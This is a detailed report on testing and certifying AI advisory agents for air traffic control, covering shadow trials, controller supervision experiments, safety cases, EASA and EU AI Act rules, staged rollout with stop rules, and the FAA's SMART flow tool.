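TAPAS, another European project, did include failures. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes simulations with staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation service provider. In one three-day exercise, controllers handled traffic from summer 2019 in two high-level sectors near Madrid. A machine learning system looked for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and proposed changes of heading, level or speed. At the highest level of automation, it carried out its solutions itself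 while the controller monitored.

The controllers wanted to see which aircraft were in conflict, how long they had, how close the aircraft would get and the best solution. Most thought further explanation wouldn't have helped, because they had little time and could judge the situation from experience. Explanations were more useful in training. Valle and colleagues conclude that trust depended more on seeing the system work well than on explanations, and that one bad failure could quickly destroy it. SESAR JU, however, presented the tests as showing that explainable AI can improve trust.

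Controllers also tended to accept solutions they wouldn't have chosen themselves, as long as these solved the conflict. That is sensible, but if a controller uses the system's own display to check a solution, the same prediction error can both produce a bad solution and make it appear to work.

In some runs, the researchers made the automated system malfunction, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues expected it from well-trained controllers, and they don't say how many of these runs there were or how long each takeover took. If there were ten, controllers who miss 26% of malfunctions would have had a 5% chance of catching them all. The participants had also spent their careers controlling traffic by hand, and they worried that after years of monitoring, controllers would no longer be able to take over in a complex situation.

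In a separate exercise, flow managers were more comfortable with full automation. They plan a day ahead and already use a EUROCONTROL algorithm that allocates delays without explanation. Their main difficulty was that the system solved overloads in several sectors together, so they had to accept or reject the whole plan, which limits the usefulness of an override when most of the plan is good.

### TRUSTY and JARVIS

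The TRUSTY project studied remote control towers. In March 2025, 17 controllers took part in simulations at ENAC, the French civil aviation university (ENAC, *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project*, 2025). They handled traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac by radio while supervising the smaller Muret-Lherm airfield, where an AI system detected events from video and sound. The test of supervision was realistic because controllers had to split their attention between two airfields, but ENAC states that the experiment was not meant to measure their performance.

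The system can also estimate workload, stress and vigilance from brain activity and skin conductance, and CORDIS describes plans to adapt the system's explanations to these estimates. CORDIS's *Resultados de proyectos* lists a validation report and a final report, but the public summary gives no figures from the experiment.

JARVIS tested an assistant for resolving conflicts. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, took part in March 2025. They worked with a conflict detection tool alone, with the tool plus advice based on expert judgement, and with the tool plus advice from an AI system trained on controllers' decisions. Comparing the second and third conditions could show whether machine learning improves on advice based on expert judgement. ENAC (2025) planned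 a second session for that May and promised results by the end of the year, but none seem to be public yet.

With eight controllers, JARVIS could detect large differences in workload or preference but not rare mistakes. Neither project can yet show how well people catch an AI system's errors.

### Whether an override makes advice safe

Errors made by an advisory tool can be hard to catch and correct, which weakens the common argument that such tools can't do much harm because a person can always overrule them. A book on air traffic control from National Academies Press makes the general point that system failures and human errors are unlikely to do damage if someone can catch and correct them.

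Time is the main limit when the agent has authority to issue clearances. Suppose AEU666 is at flight level 300 and BAW123 is level at 280, and their tracks will keep them within 5 miles of each other for the next minute. The agent wrongly clears BAW123 to climb, and it does so at 2,000 feet a minute. It will break the 1,000-foot minimum after 30 seconds. These are plausible times for a supervising controller to stop it, counted from the start of the climb:

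| Step | Already watching the pair | Looking elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the climb | 6 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Understand that AEU666 is in the way | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Decide what to do | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Wait for a free frequency | None | 5 seconds |
| Give the instruction and hear the readback | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Crew starts to level off | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
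| Total | 25 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Vertical distance left | About 1,170 feet | About 230 feet |

The controller who was already watching overrides barely in time, and BAW123 still needs a few seconds to stop climbing. The other controller can also override but does so too late.

The times in the table are illustrative. None of the experiments above measured them, but a trial team could do so at the trial position. Metzger and Parasuraman's two-minute delay was for conflicts that developed over several minutes, so it can't simply replace the 20 seconds in the second column. It suggests, though, that 20 seconds may be optimistic for a busy sector.

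Supervisors also have to decide when a situation is bad enough to justify taking over. Dekker and Woods studied this decision with controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, and call it the dilemma of management by exception. Supervisors who step in early may interrupt a good plan, but if they wait for proof that the plan is bad, they may have no time left to change it.

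Advice that needs approval avoids this race because nothing happens until the controller accepts it, but the controller can still accept a bad clearance. If one suggestion in 1,000 is unsafe and the controller catches 95% of those, one unsafe suggestion gets through in every 20,000 made. If the developers then improve the agent so that only one suggestion in 10,000 is unsafe, but the controller relaxes and catches only half of those, the rate is still one in 20,000. The real catch rate might fall by less, but a provider can't assume that it stays the same.

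Requiring the controller's approval also gives no protection when the agent overlooks a conflict, because there is no suggestion to reject and the controller has to find the conflict unaided. Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment gives providers reason to worry about this kind of failure. A regulator that requires human oversight therefore needs evidence that controllers can catch the agent's errors, as well as a way for them to reject its suggestions.

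### Keeping supervisors alert

Supporters of these tools can reply that the failures come from poor design and training, and that both can improve. Some evidence supports this. The controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study did better with a reliable aid than without one, and those in TAPAS took over successfully whenever the system malfunctioned.

A better display can give the supervisor more time in the example above. If the screen shows the agent's clearance as it goes out and highlights AEU666, the supervisor can begin to respond about 15 seconds before BAW123 starts to climb. If they notice within five seconds instead of 20, and the other steps take as long as before, BAW123 will have climbed for only 23 seconds when the crew starts to level off. About 1,230 feet will be left, even though the controller was looking elsewhere.

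Another option is to hold each clearance for ten seconds so that the supervisor can veto it. Two airliners meeting head-on can get 2.7 miles closer in that time, so the delay might be reasonable for a routine climb but not for an urgent turn.

Veyrié and colleagues propose a more limited form of automation in their project, CODA, in which the assistant does only supporting tasks and the controller remains responsible for separation. Depending on traffic and the controller's condition, the assistant would give information, recommend actions for approval, or start actions that the controller can veto. The screen would always show who is responsible for each task. The paper describes the design and workshops with controllers, so it shows what controllers might accept but not whether the design keeps them alert.

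Controllers have to be trained to take over from the tool as well as to use it. The controllers in TAPAS wanted a warning when the system was malfunctioning and enough training to regain control. Regular sessions without the tool could also keep their skills from fading, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show how many sessions they would need.

Planted errors are a more direct way to test supervision and keep people alert. Airport security uses a version of this, in which X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to a scan of a real bag. Shadow mode is well suited to it because a bad clearance shown at the trial position can't reach an aircraft. The team could:

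1. Ask instructors to write several kinds of error, including unsafe clearances and conflicts that the agent appears to have missed.
2. Insert them into the output at the trial position, without telling the off-duty controller when or how many.
3. Record which errors the controller catches, how long each takes, and how many good clearances they reject.
4. Compare quiet and busy periods, and early and late parts of a session.

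By the rule of three, a controller who catches 30 out of 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 10%. To show that a group of controllers misses no more than 1%, the team would need to plant about 300 errors and the controllers would need to catch them all. At five errors an hour, that would take 60 hours.

Someone who sees five errors an hour will search harder than someone who hardly ever sees one. If the agent makes 40 suggestions an hour and one in 1,000 is unsafe, a supervisor in live operation will see an unsafe one about every 25 hours. Collecting 300 unsafe suggestions at that rate would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. A practical trial could use several error rates to measure how quickly detection declines as errors become rarer, though researchers would still have to extrapolate to the rates expected in service.

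After the tool enters service, a provider could try to keep controllers alert by giving them regular sessions with planted errors in simulators and at isolated trial positions. This would be safer than planting errors in live use, where a controller might accept one and the software would have to withdraw it before it reached the pilot. If that safeguard failed, the exercise itself would create a danger.

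## The safety case and the regulators' requirements

A regulator needs the air navigation service provider to connect its test results to a claim in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An AI agent that goes through a shadow trial needs two safety cases, one for running it beside the control room and one for letting it advise controllers, because the two uses create different dangers.

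### One case for the trial, another for the service

The trial case is an argument that connecting and running the equipment leaves the present service as safe as it was. Its evidence comes from the isolation tests, the rules for trial staff and the ability to disconnect the trial at any moment. None of this depends on how good the agent is, so an agent that issued random clearances could pass as long as no controller or pilot received them. A regulator that permits a shadow trial is therefore not endorsing the agent.

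The trial's safety case is based on the assumption that nobody handling traffic will act on the output, so it stops being valid once a working controller can see that output. A provider would need a second safety case before moving the screen to the controller's desk in the way that NASA's team moved its storm-routing display to the airline's operations desk.

This service case claims that the agent is fit for a particular later use. Suppose the agent will suggest clearances to the controller of one en route sector, who approves each one before speaking it. The agent works only within a stated operating envelope of up to 12 aircraft, with no thunderstorms, holding or emergencies. The top claim is that the sector will be at least as safe with this advice as without it.

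### A small argument for an advisory agent

The top claim depends on five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Support from shadow running |
|---|---|---|
| The agent performs well inside its envelope | Exams, closed-loop simulation, stress tests, expert grading | Strong for detecting conflicts, weak for the clearances |
| The live data are good enough | Checks on the feed, fault logs, tests with corrupted data | Strong |
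| Controllers catch bad advice and notice missing advice | Simulator sessions and planted errors | Weak in active mode, none in passive mode |
| The agent fails safely | Deliberate faults and timed takeovers | Weak |
| Later changes don't invalidate the evidence | Version control, repeat tests, rules on who approves a change | None for the procedure, weak for comparing versions |

Shadow running is also the best way to find out whether the envelope is practical. If the number of aircraft rises above 12 six times in an eight-hour shift, the controller will lose the advice six times, always as the sector gets busier. The developers could reduce the switching by turning the advice off at 13 aircraft and back on only at 10, but the controller would then work without it for longer. The team can try both rules on the trial log, because the number of aircraft in the sector doesn't depend on the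 agent's clearances, unless they would have changed how long flights stayed there.

To fail safely, the agent has to stop advising, make it obvious that it has stopped, and leave traffic that the controller can handle. Live feeds contain real faults, so a shadow trial can show whether the alarm goes off, but not whether a controller who has relied on the agent for an hour can then manage alone. Ensured separation also helps, because a sudden shutdown then creates no immediate conflict, though some flights will still be waiting to climb.

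For the last sub-claim, the provider should decide in advance what counts as a change. New network weights count, and so does a new sector boundary or message format, even if the agent itself is the same. The team can run each new version on all the inputs in the trial log and have controllers review any clearances that have changed. The new version still needs closed-loop tests.

### The weakest sub-claim sets the limit

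Few assessors would put exact numbers on their confidence in such claims, but the arithmetic is instructive. If $p_i$ is the confidence in sub-claim $i$, and nobody knows how the possible errors are related, the confidence that all five hold lies between two limits:

$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{5}(1-p_i)\;\le\;P(\text{all five hold})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

With 95% confidence in each, the total could be as low as 75%. If confidence in the controllers' supervision is only 60%, the total lies between 40% and 60%. Another year of shadow running might raise confidence in the data from 95% to 99%, which would lift the lower limit to 44% and leave the upper limit at 60%. The provider would do better to spend that year on supervision experiments.

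The calculation also assumes that the five sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim. They leave out cyberattacks, for instance, which a real safety case would need to cover.

### The Turing case study

The Alan Turing Institute's case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, works through part of a service case for a hypothetical trial. In the scenario, a reinforcement-learning agent has passed Machine Basic Training and recommends clearances for live traffic in one London sector, while a controller decides what to tell pilots. This advisory trial would come after a shadow trial. The real agent is still in simulation research, and its developers have published no exam grades for it.

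The agent in the case study is a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 8,320 adjustable numbers. Training rewards it for keeping aircraft apart, keeping them near their routes and avoiding excessive instructions. The developers freeze it before the trial, so it doesn't learn from live traffic.

The case study's top claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable enough for controllers to supervise it, engineers to investigate it and regulators to evaluate it. These groups need different explanations of the same recommendation, such as turning AEU666 right by 20 degrees.

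The controller has a few seconds and wants to know why this aircraft should turn, why now and why by that much. A useful explanation might be that AEU666 will otherwise pass 4 miles from BAW123 at the same level. It should use the terms of the UK's Manual of Air Traffic Services, since the controller has to turn the recommendation into standard radio phrases. A longer explanation would draw attention away from the traffic, and most controllers in TAPAS didn't want one.

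An engineer has days to investigate and may want to know why the turn was 20 degrees when 10 would have been enough. If the reward for staying near the route was small during training compared with the reward for separation, the agent may have learned to make large turns everywhere. The engineer can retrain it with different reward weights and compare its behaviour.

A regulator is less interested in this one turn. The case study suggests giving the regulator evidence that links the agent's behaviour to the standards for human controllers, with records of who designed the reward, which traffic the agent trained on and which version ran. The team has to keep these records during the trial, because reconstructing them later would be less reliable.

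An explanation that sounds right may still be wrong. One method in the case study is to change an input and see whether the recommendation changes. If the agent still recommends turning AEU666 after an engineer moves BAW123 far away, BAW123 wasn't the reason. Engineers can run this check on thousands of logged decisions from a shadow trial. But they have to be careful with large changes, because the altered traffic may be unlike anything in the agent's training.

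Explainability also covers only part of safety. The case study raises the possibility that the reward undervalues a rare but critical danger. The agent would then make the same mistake whenever that danger arose, and an accurate explanation of each clearance might not reveal it. Closed-loop tests of that danger would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

According to the case study, there is no established route for approving a reinforcement-learning agent in a safety-critical air traffic role, and no precedent for a live trial of one. The trial is meant to produce evidence for a future framework. This is somewhat circular, since the regulator would need much of that evidence before allowing the trial. Exams, simulation and shadow running can provide some of this evidence beforehand, because none of them requires anyone to accept the agent's advice on real traffic.

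For the advisory trial itself, the case study proposes a dedicated safety officer, observers from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), and a board that sets conditions for starting and stopping. It leaves open who should have the power to halt the trial. It would be sensible to let the controller or shift supervisor halt it at once without giving reasons, and to let only the board restart it.

### Why tracing code to requirements fails

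Conventional assurance starts with written requirements. Engineers break each one into smaller requirements, write code to meet them, and link every piece of code to the requirement it serves. They then test whether the code meets the requirements and check whether the tests have run all of it. Code that can't be linked to a requirement is a warning sign, because its purpose is unknown.

This works for Hawk, Project Bluebird's rule-based agent. An engineer can point to the rule that made it stop a climb and to the expert advice behind the rule. (Tracing shows only that the code follows the rules. Hawk's rules still failed the exam on safety.)

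It works badly for the neural network in the case study. The network might be required to keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart, but no requirement explains why one of its 8,320 numbers is −0.28 instead of −0.31. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) write in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning infers a function from data instead of hard-coding it from requirements. EASA similarly says that engineers may be unable to describe such behaviour fully by breaking requirements down.

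Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either. The program that runs the network multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, so a single test can run every line. The network's behaviour depends on which of its 128 hidden neurons are active. There are up to $2^{128}$ combinations, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. Many can never occur, but testers still couldn't test all the rest.

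A frozen network that always selects its highest-rated action gives the same output for the same input, but engineers can't easily predict its output for a slightly different input. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, from the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which isn't quite the problem with such a network.

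### What learning assurance checks instead

Learning assurance moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training process. EASA's concept paper and the draft industry standard develop the idea in detail. In outline, a developer has to:

1. Define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the model is meant to work, such as aircraft types, traffic levels and winds.
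2. Show that the data are accurate and cover those conditions, and keep separate data for training and final testing.
3. Record how the model was trained, so that someone else can repeat and examine the process.
4. Measure its errors on unseen data, overall and in each important group of cases, and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output.
5. Check that the version installed in the operational system behaves like the one that passed the tests.
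6. Watch for falling performance or unfamiliar conditions once the system is in use.

The main difficulty is deciding how much data and testing is enough. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement describes a two-year research project, led by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, to find concrete ways to meet these demands. The project studied whether data are complete, whether models generalise to new cases, and how well they tolerate disturbances.

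### Wake turbulence as an early example

An airliner's wake is two spinning columns of air that can roll a following aircraft. The usual minimum distances between aircraft allow for wakes that linger, but some wakes fade quickly, and a crosswind may blow a wake off the approach path. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that reduces the distance when it is safe to do so.

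One model predicts how long the wake will take to drift clear of the runway's extended centreline, and another how long it will take to weaken enough. Either is sufficient, so the tool uses the shorter time. In an invented example, the wake drifts clear after 70 seconds and weakens enough after 95. At 140 knots, an aircraft kept 4 miles behind the leader would arrive after 103 seconds, so the tool could save up to 33 seconds if no other rule required more space. A separate model checks whether the training data contained enough flights in similar winds. If not, the normal distance applies.

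The tool follows a more general design. One model predicts an expected value $f(x)$, such as the time an aircraft needs to reach the runway, and another adds a safety buffer $b(x)$. (The wake tool combines the two.) For a true value $y$ and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, the design has to satisfy

$$P\big(f(x)+b(x)<y\big)<\alpha$$

If the provider and regulator accept errors in 2% of cases, the buffer has to be large enough for the other 98%.

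De Petris and colleagues also require the error rate to be similar in different conditions, because an average can hide a dangerously high rate in one group of flights. Suppose one aircraft type makes up 5% of arrivals and the prediction is too short for 30% of them. If it is too short for only 0.5% of the other arrivals, the overall rate is still about 2%. The design therefore includes separate tests for each aircraft type, airline, runway and wind band, and uses a cautious fallback wherever the model hasn't been shown to meet the target.

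These checks need four separate sets of data: one to train the predictor, one to train the buffer, one to decide where the model can be trusted, and one for the final test. The team also tried artificial rare cases on a related tool for spacing arrivals, and expected it to become more cautious. They tested the wake tool only on records from its own airport. Their design checks most features one at a time, so an aircraft type and a wind band might each pass even if they rarely appeared together in the training data. The design includes no monitoring after the tool enters service.

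Much of this approach would suit the learned parts of an air traffic agent that predict climbs or speeds. A lidar, which measures wind with laser light, can record when a wake actually drifted away. A clearance has no such true value to be checked against, so the error rate in the formula has no obvious meaning for it. An agent that uses machine learning for its predictions and written rules for its decisions, as EUROCONTROL plans for ARGOS, would therefore be easier to assure than one that also learns its decisions.

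### The rules in late 2026

Only one of the main documents in this table sets binding requirements for changes to air traffic services, and it wasn't written with AI in mind.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/373 | In force | Safety assessment of changes to air traffic services |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
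| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft, consultation closed | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, consultation closed | Trustworthiness of data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Development and assurance of machine-learning components |
| CAA's CAP 2970 | Guidance | Transparency, explainability and human oversight |
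| US AI safety assurance roadmap | Published plan | How the US regulator intends to develop its approach |

Regulation 2017/373 treats equipment, procedures and people as a single functional system. A provider that wants to change any of them has to notify its national authority, which decides whether to review the change. If the authority reviews it, the provider needs approval before putting the change into service. The provider's assessment has to cover the parts being changed, their interaction with everything else, the transition into service and planned ways of working after a failure.

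The provider also has to set measurable safety criteria and give a complete, documented and valid argument that the change will meet them and keep meeting them. The criteria must normally require that the service is predicted to be as safe as before, though the provider can try to justify a reduction in safety. The top claim in the example above follows this test. A good shadow record alone would not be enough, because the regulation includes people and failures in the assessment.

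The regulation probably also applies in a small way to the trial. A passive agent provides no air traffic service, but the equipment that copies the live data is a change to the operational system. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, so NATS owes the CAA similar duties.

In the EU, Regulation 2023/1768 requires ground-based air traffic equipment to have a certificate or a declaration of compliance. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) concerns guidance on this regulation. An agent that helps separate aircraft would probably need a certificate. The provider would still have to assess the change in its own control centre, where the traffic, staff and procedures may differ from those the manufacturer assumed.

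EASA hasn't yet added AI requirements to these rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its official outline of the rulemaking task, lists Regulation 2017/373 among the laws EASA intends to amend. EASA's *Opinion No 05/2026* proposes changes to that regulation, but they mainly concern weather services.

In November 2025, EASA opened its first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07, for three months of comments. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal is meant to help prepare for future requirements on AI assistance and human-AI teamwork. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes it as a general framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the first proposal but not the second, so the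 specific rules for air traffic may be late.

That paper also has implications for digital twins. EASA thinks that a tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if somebody independently checks all its output, but that a tool whose unchecked output people rely on for safety should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. If that principle applies to simulators, a provider couldn't use a twin's assessment of thousands of shadow clearances as key evidence without first showing that the twin was reliable enough for that purpose. The same paper warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and raises the question of whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

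Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper matters to Project Bluebird because it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules or logic, so the guidance might cover Hawk as well as the learned agent. Until EASA adopts the text, developers can use it to prepare their evidence but can't rely on it for approval.

ED-324, which the US standards body SAE International will publish as ARP6983, has also taken longer than planned. SAE International (2025) expected it in June 2026, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. It covers ground equipment as well as aircraft, according to EUROCAE (2026). A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so the first edition probably won't be enough for an agent like the one in the Turing case study.

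The case study describes CAP 2970 as the most relevant UK guidance but calls it incomplete. A provider can use it to decide what to document, then discuss with the CAA what else the safety case needs. The US regulator's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing methods and gives no approval route. It separates learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A shadow trial of a frozen agent provides evidence about the version that will enter service, but an agent that kept learning could soon behave differently from the version tested.

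### Whether the EU AI Act calls these systems high-risk

The legal texts suggest that air traffic systems on the ground are not high-risk under the AI Act, although summaries of the Act often imply that air traffic systems are. The Turing case study calls the high-risk classification likely, and Squire Patton Boggs' *Why are product conformity regimes relevant to high risk AI systems* expects it for many AI systems in aerospace.

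The Act classifies some systems as high-risk because of how people use them. Its entry on infrastructure includes road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. The entry doesn't name air traffic. Other systems are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. The product has to fall under a law listed in the Act's Annex I, according to the Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*. The annex, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, lists the EU's main aviation regulation only for unmanned aircraft, their parts and their remote controls.

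An agent that advises controllers in a control centre fits neither description, so the Act's high-risk rules probably don't apply to it directly. Even for products under the aviation regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, limits which of the Act's articles apply.

The requirements reach air traffic control indirectly, through *Article 108* of the AI Act. It amends the aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. The amended articles include those on air traffic service providers and their equipment, and the July law extended the duty to seven more articles (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). NPA 2025-07 is EASA's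 first attempt to turn the requirements into aviation specifications.

The phrase "taken into account" gives the Commission some freedom to adapt the requirements. It also means that a provider can't tell from the Act's new dates for high-risk systems, December 2027 and August 2028, when air traffic rules will arrive. That depends on EASA's rulemaking.

The July law also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An agent that keeps aircraft apart clearly qualifies. According to the law's introduction, the first part of the definition excludes systems that serve solely to improve efficiency, so a developer might argue that a flow tool is excluded because its only purpose is to reduce delays. The tool could still qualify under the second part if a faulty plan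 might send a sector more aircraft than its controllers can handle safely.

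## Moving from shadow running to advice in live operations

The system is in advisory use once the agent's output appears on the working controller's screen. Suppose it suggests stopping BAW123's climb at flight level 290 and the controller accepts. The radar recording then shows how the agent's plan turned out, which no shadow trial could do. But if the agent has overlooked another aircraft at that level and the controller doesn't notice, BAW123 will fly into a real conflict.

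The recording also no longer shows how the controller's own plan would have turned out. To find out whether the advice helped, the team has to simulate that plan or compare similar traffic with and without the tool.

People who act on a forecast can make it look wrong. Suppose a flow tool predicts that 52 flights will enter a sector that can take 40, and managers reroute 15 of them, so only 37 arrive. A simple accuracy score would record an error of 15 flights, although the forecast may have been exactly right. The team would do better to log every reroute and add those flights back before scoring. Scoring only the forecasts that nobody acted on would mostly test the tool on quiet sectors.

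Controllers also filter the advice. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are unsafe. The controllers reject 45 of the unsafe ones, along with 155 safe ones they don't like. Of the 800 suggestions they accept, 5 are unsafe, or about 0.6%. A provider that took this for the agent's own error rate and let it act without approval would face a rate of 5%, eight times as high. The log therefore has to include the rejected suggestions, and reviewers have to judge them as they would in shadow mode, since no aircraft followed them.

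### From quiet traffic to limited authority

A provider can limit the damage from such errors by increasing the agent's influence in small steps. For an agent that suggests clearances in one sector, the steps might look like this (the traffic limits are illustrative):

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to start | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Produce clearances that nobody in the sector sees | Isolation tests | The trial disturbs the control room |
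| Advice in quiet periods | Suggest clearances for up to 6 aircraft in good weather, with a second controller watching | A pass on safety in the exam; controllers who catch planted errors | A loss of separation linked to advice; stale data without an alarm; too many unsafe suggestions |
| Advice in normal traffic | Suggest clearances for up to 12 aircraft | Controllers who cope with a sudden shutdown at 12 aircraft in the simulator | The same, or controllers who start to miss planted errors in simulator checks |
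| Limited authority | Issue one routine kind of clearance after a short delay for a veto | A low enough error rate for that clearance, with rejected suggestions counted | Any unsafe clearance that reaches a pilot |

A good record in quiet traffic is weak evidence that the next, busier stage will go well. Doubling the number of aircraft from six to 12 raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 15 to 66. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, controllers who monitored traffic were slower to spot conflicts only when traffic was heavy, so the problem might not appear in a quiet stage. The provider should test controllers in heavy simulated traffic before it raises the limit on aircraft numbers.

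### When to stop

A single serious event, such as a loss of separation after a controller followed the agent's advice, should be enough to stop the trial. For more common events, the team needs to limit how many can occur before the trial stops, because even a good agent will occasionally make an unsafe suggestion.

Suppose shadow running led the provider to expect one unsafe suggestion in 1,000, and it would want to stop if the rate were really four in 1,000. It could review the suggestions in blocks of 2,000, or about 50 hours' worth at 40 an hour, and return to shadow mode if a block contains six unsafe ones. If $m$ is the expected number of unsafe suggestions in a block and they occur independently, the chance of stopping is

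$$P(X \ge 6) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}$$

At the expected rate, $m$ is 2 and the chance of a needless stop is 1.7% in each block. At four times that rate, $m$ is 8 and the chance of stopping is 81% in the first block and about 96% by the end of the second. The team can stop as soon as the sixth unsafe suggestion appears. Over ten blocks, an agent that performs as expected has about a 15% chance of at least one needless stop. That seems acceptable, since a needless stop takes some weeks of review and harms nobody.

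The rule works only if reviewers grade the suggestions quickly. At 40 suggestions an hour and eight hours a day, an agent makes nearly 10,000 in a month. Someone outside the project should decide whether the limit has been reached, because the project team may reclassify the sixth case to meet its launch date.

### A way back

A provider can switch the advice off safely only while its controllers can handle the traffic without it. Suppose a sector's limit is 12 aircraft and the provider raises it to 15 because the advice saves time. If the agent then fails when the sector is full, the controller has three aircraft too many. If each flight spends 12 minutes in the sector and neighbouring sectors cut arrivals to one a minute, the count takes 12 minutes to fall back to 12. Keeping the old limit avoids this but gives up the extra capacity, which may have been the reason for buying the tool. The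 provider could raise the limit later, once controllers have coped in a simulator with losing the agent while handling 15 aircraft.

Switching off a flow tool is less urgent but doesn't undo its plan. Some flights will already be flying their new routes, and others will be waiting at the gate with new departure times. Managers need a copy of the plan outside the tool so they can run the rest of the day by hand.

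### Monitoring after a software change

When developers produce a new version, the provider can run it in shadow mode while the old one keeps advising. Reviewers then compare the two versions' suggestions on the same traffic, and the new version goes through the same advisory stages as the old one did, perhaps more quickly. Controllers need to know what has changed. They may have learned that the old version is bad at judging slow climbs and check those carefully. If the new version handles climbs well but makes mistakes with descents, controllers could miss more errors even though its error rate is lower.

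Monitoring has to continue even when the software stays the same, because traffic and people's habits change. If controllers start accepting 95% of suggestions instead of 70%, the agent may suit the traffic better, or the controllers may have stopped checking its suggestions. Response times can help to show which is happening. If the typical time from suggestion to acceptance falls from six seconds to one, few controllers can still be checking properly.

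The controllers' own clearances also become less useful as a standard for judging the agent. Many will be copies of its suggestions, so agreement between the two will rise even if neither has improved. Developers who retrain the agent on those clearances would partly be training it to imitate itself. Regular sessions without the agent would provide independent examples and give controllers practice working without it.

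### SMART, a flow tool in advisory use

The FAA began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around Washington on 21 September 2026. SMART plans traffic flows and does not separate aircraft. According to the FAA's SMART fact sheet, it is a "planning layer" and controllers remain responsible for separation.

The FAA announced its contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence on 22 June. The announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes two linked systems. One estimates demand and capacity across the country. The other, SMART, uses that data to coordinate schedules and routes before flights depart. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the often-quoted $875 million is the value of the whole 12-year contract, not the price of SMART alone.

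SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. With so many streams, at least one will often be faulty. If each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, at least one would be faulty about 18% of the time. Tests with missing data therefore reflect fairly normal conditions.

According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, specialists in Washington review the data and send their recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that control the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Several people can reject a bad plan before it affects a flight, but if they all check it against SMART's own forecast, they can all miss an error in that forecast.

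### What is known about testing

The FAA doesn't appear to have published a test report or said whether it ran SMART in shadow mode before the launch. Its fact sheet and contract announcement mention neither. Only 13 weeks passed between the announcement and first use, and in June Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy still spoke of beginning to develop the software. The FAA may have done tests it hasn't made public. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive called the technology commercially proven, and airlines already use the company's products. That experience is relevant, but the FAA has to fit every airline's flights into the same airspace, while an airline plans its own.

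Shadow running would have suited SMART's forecasts well. The FAA could have compared the predicted and actual number of flights in each sector every hour through the summer storms, correcting for any reroutes that managers made anyway. It could then have published the errors for forecasts made one hour, three hours and a day ahead, and for days with missing data.

### The dispute over the launch

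Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it launched. He objected to the agency using his constituents as "guinea pigs" (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). Beyer said he had learned that controllers had no part in the design and received no training before local airports adopted the tool. He wanted it suspended at least until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests showed it was safe.

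The chief executives of United, Delta, American and Southwest praised SMART in the FAA's launch announcement. Days earlier, Politico had reported that airlines were alarmed by the pace and couldn't find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026). These positions are compatible, since an airline can want fewer delays and still worry about a rushed launch.

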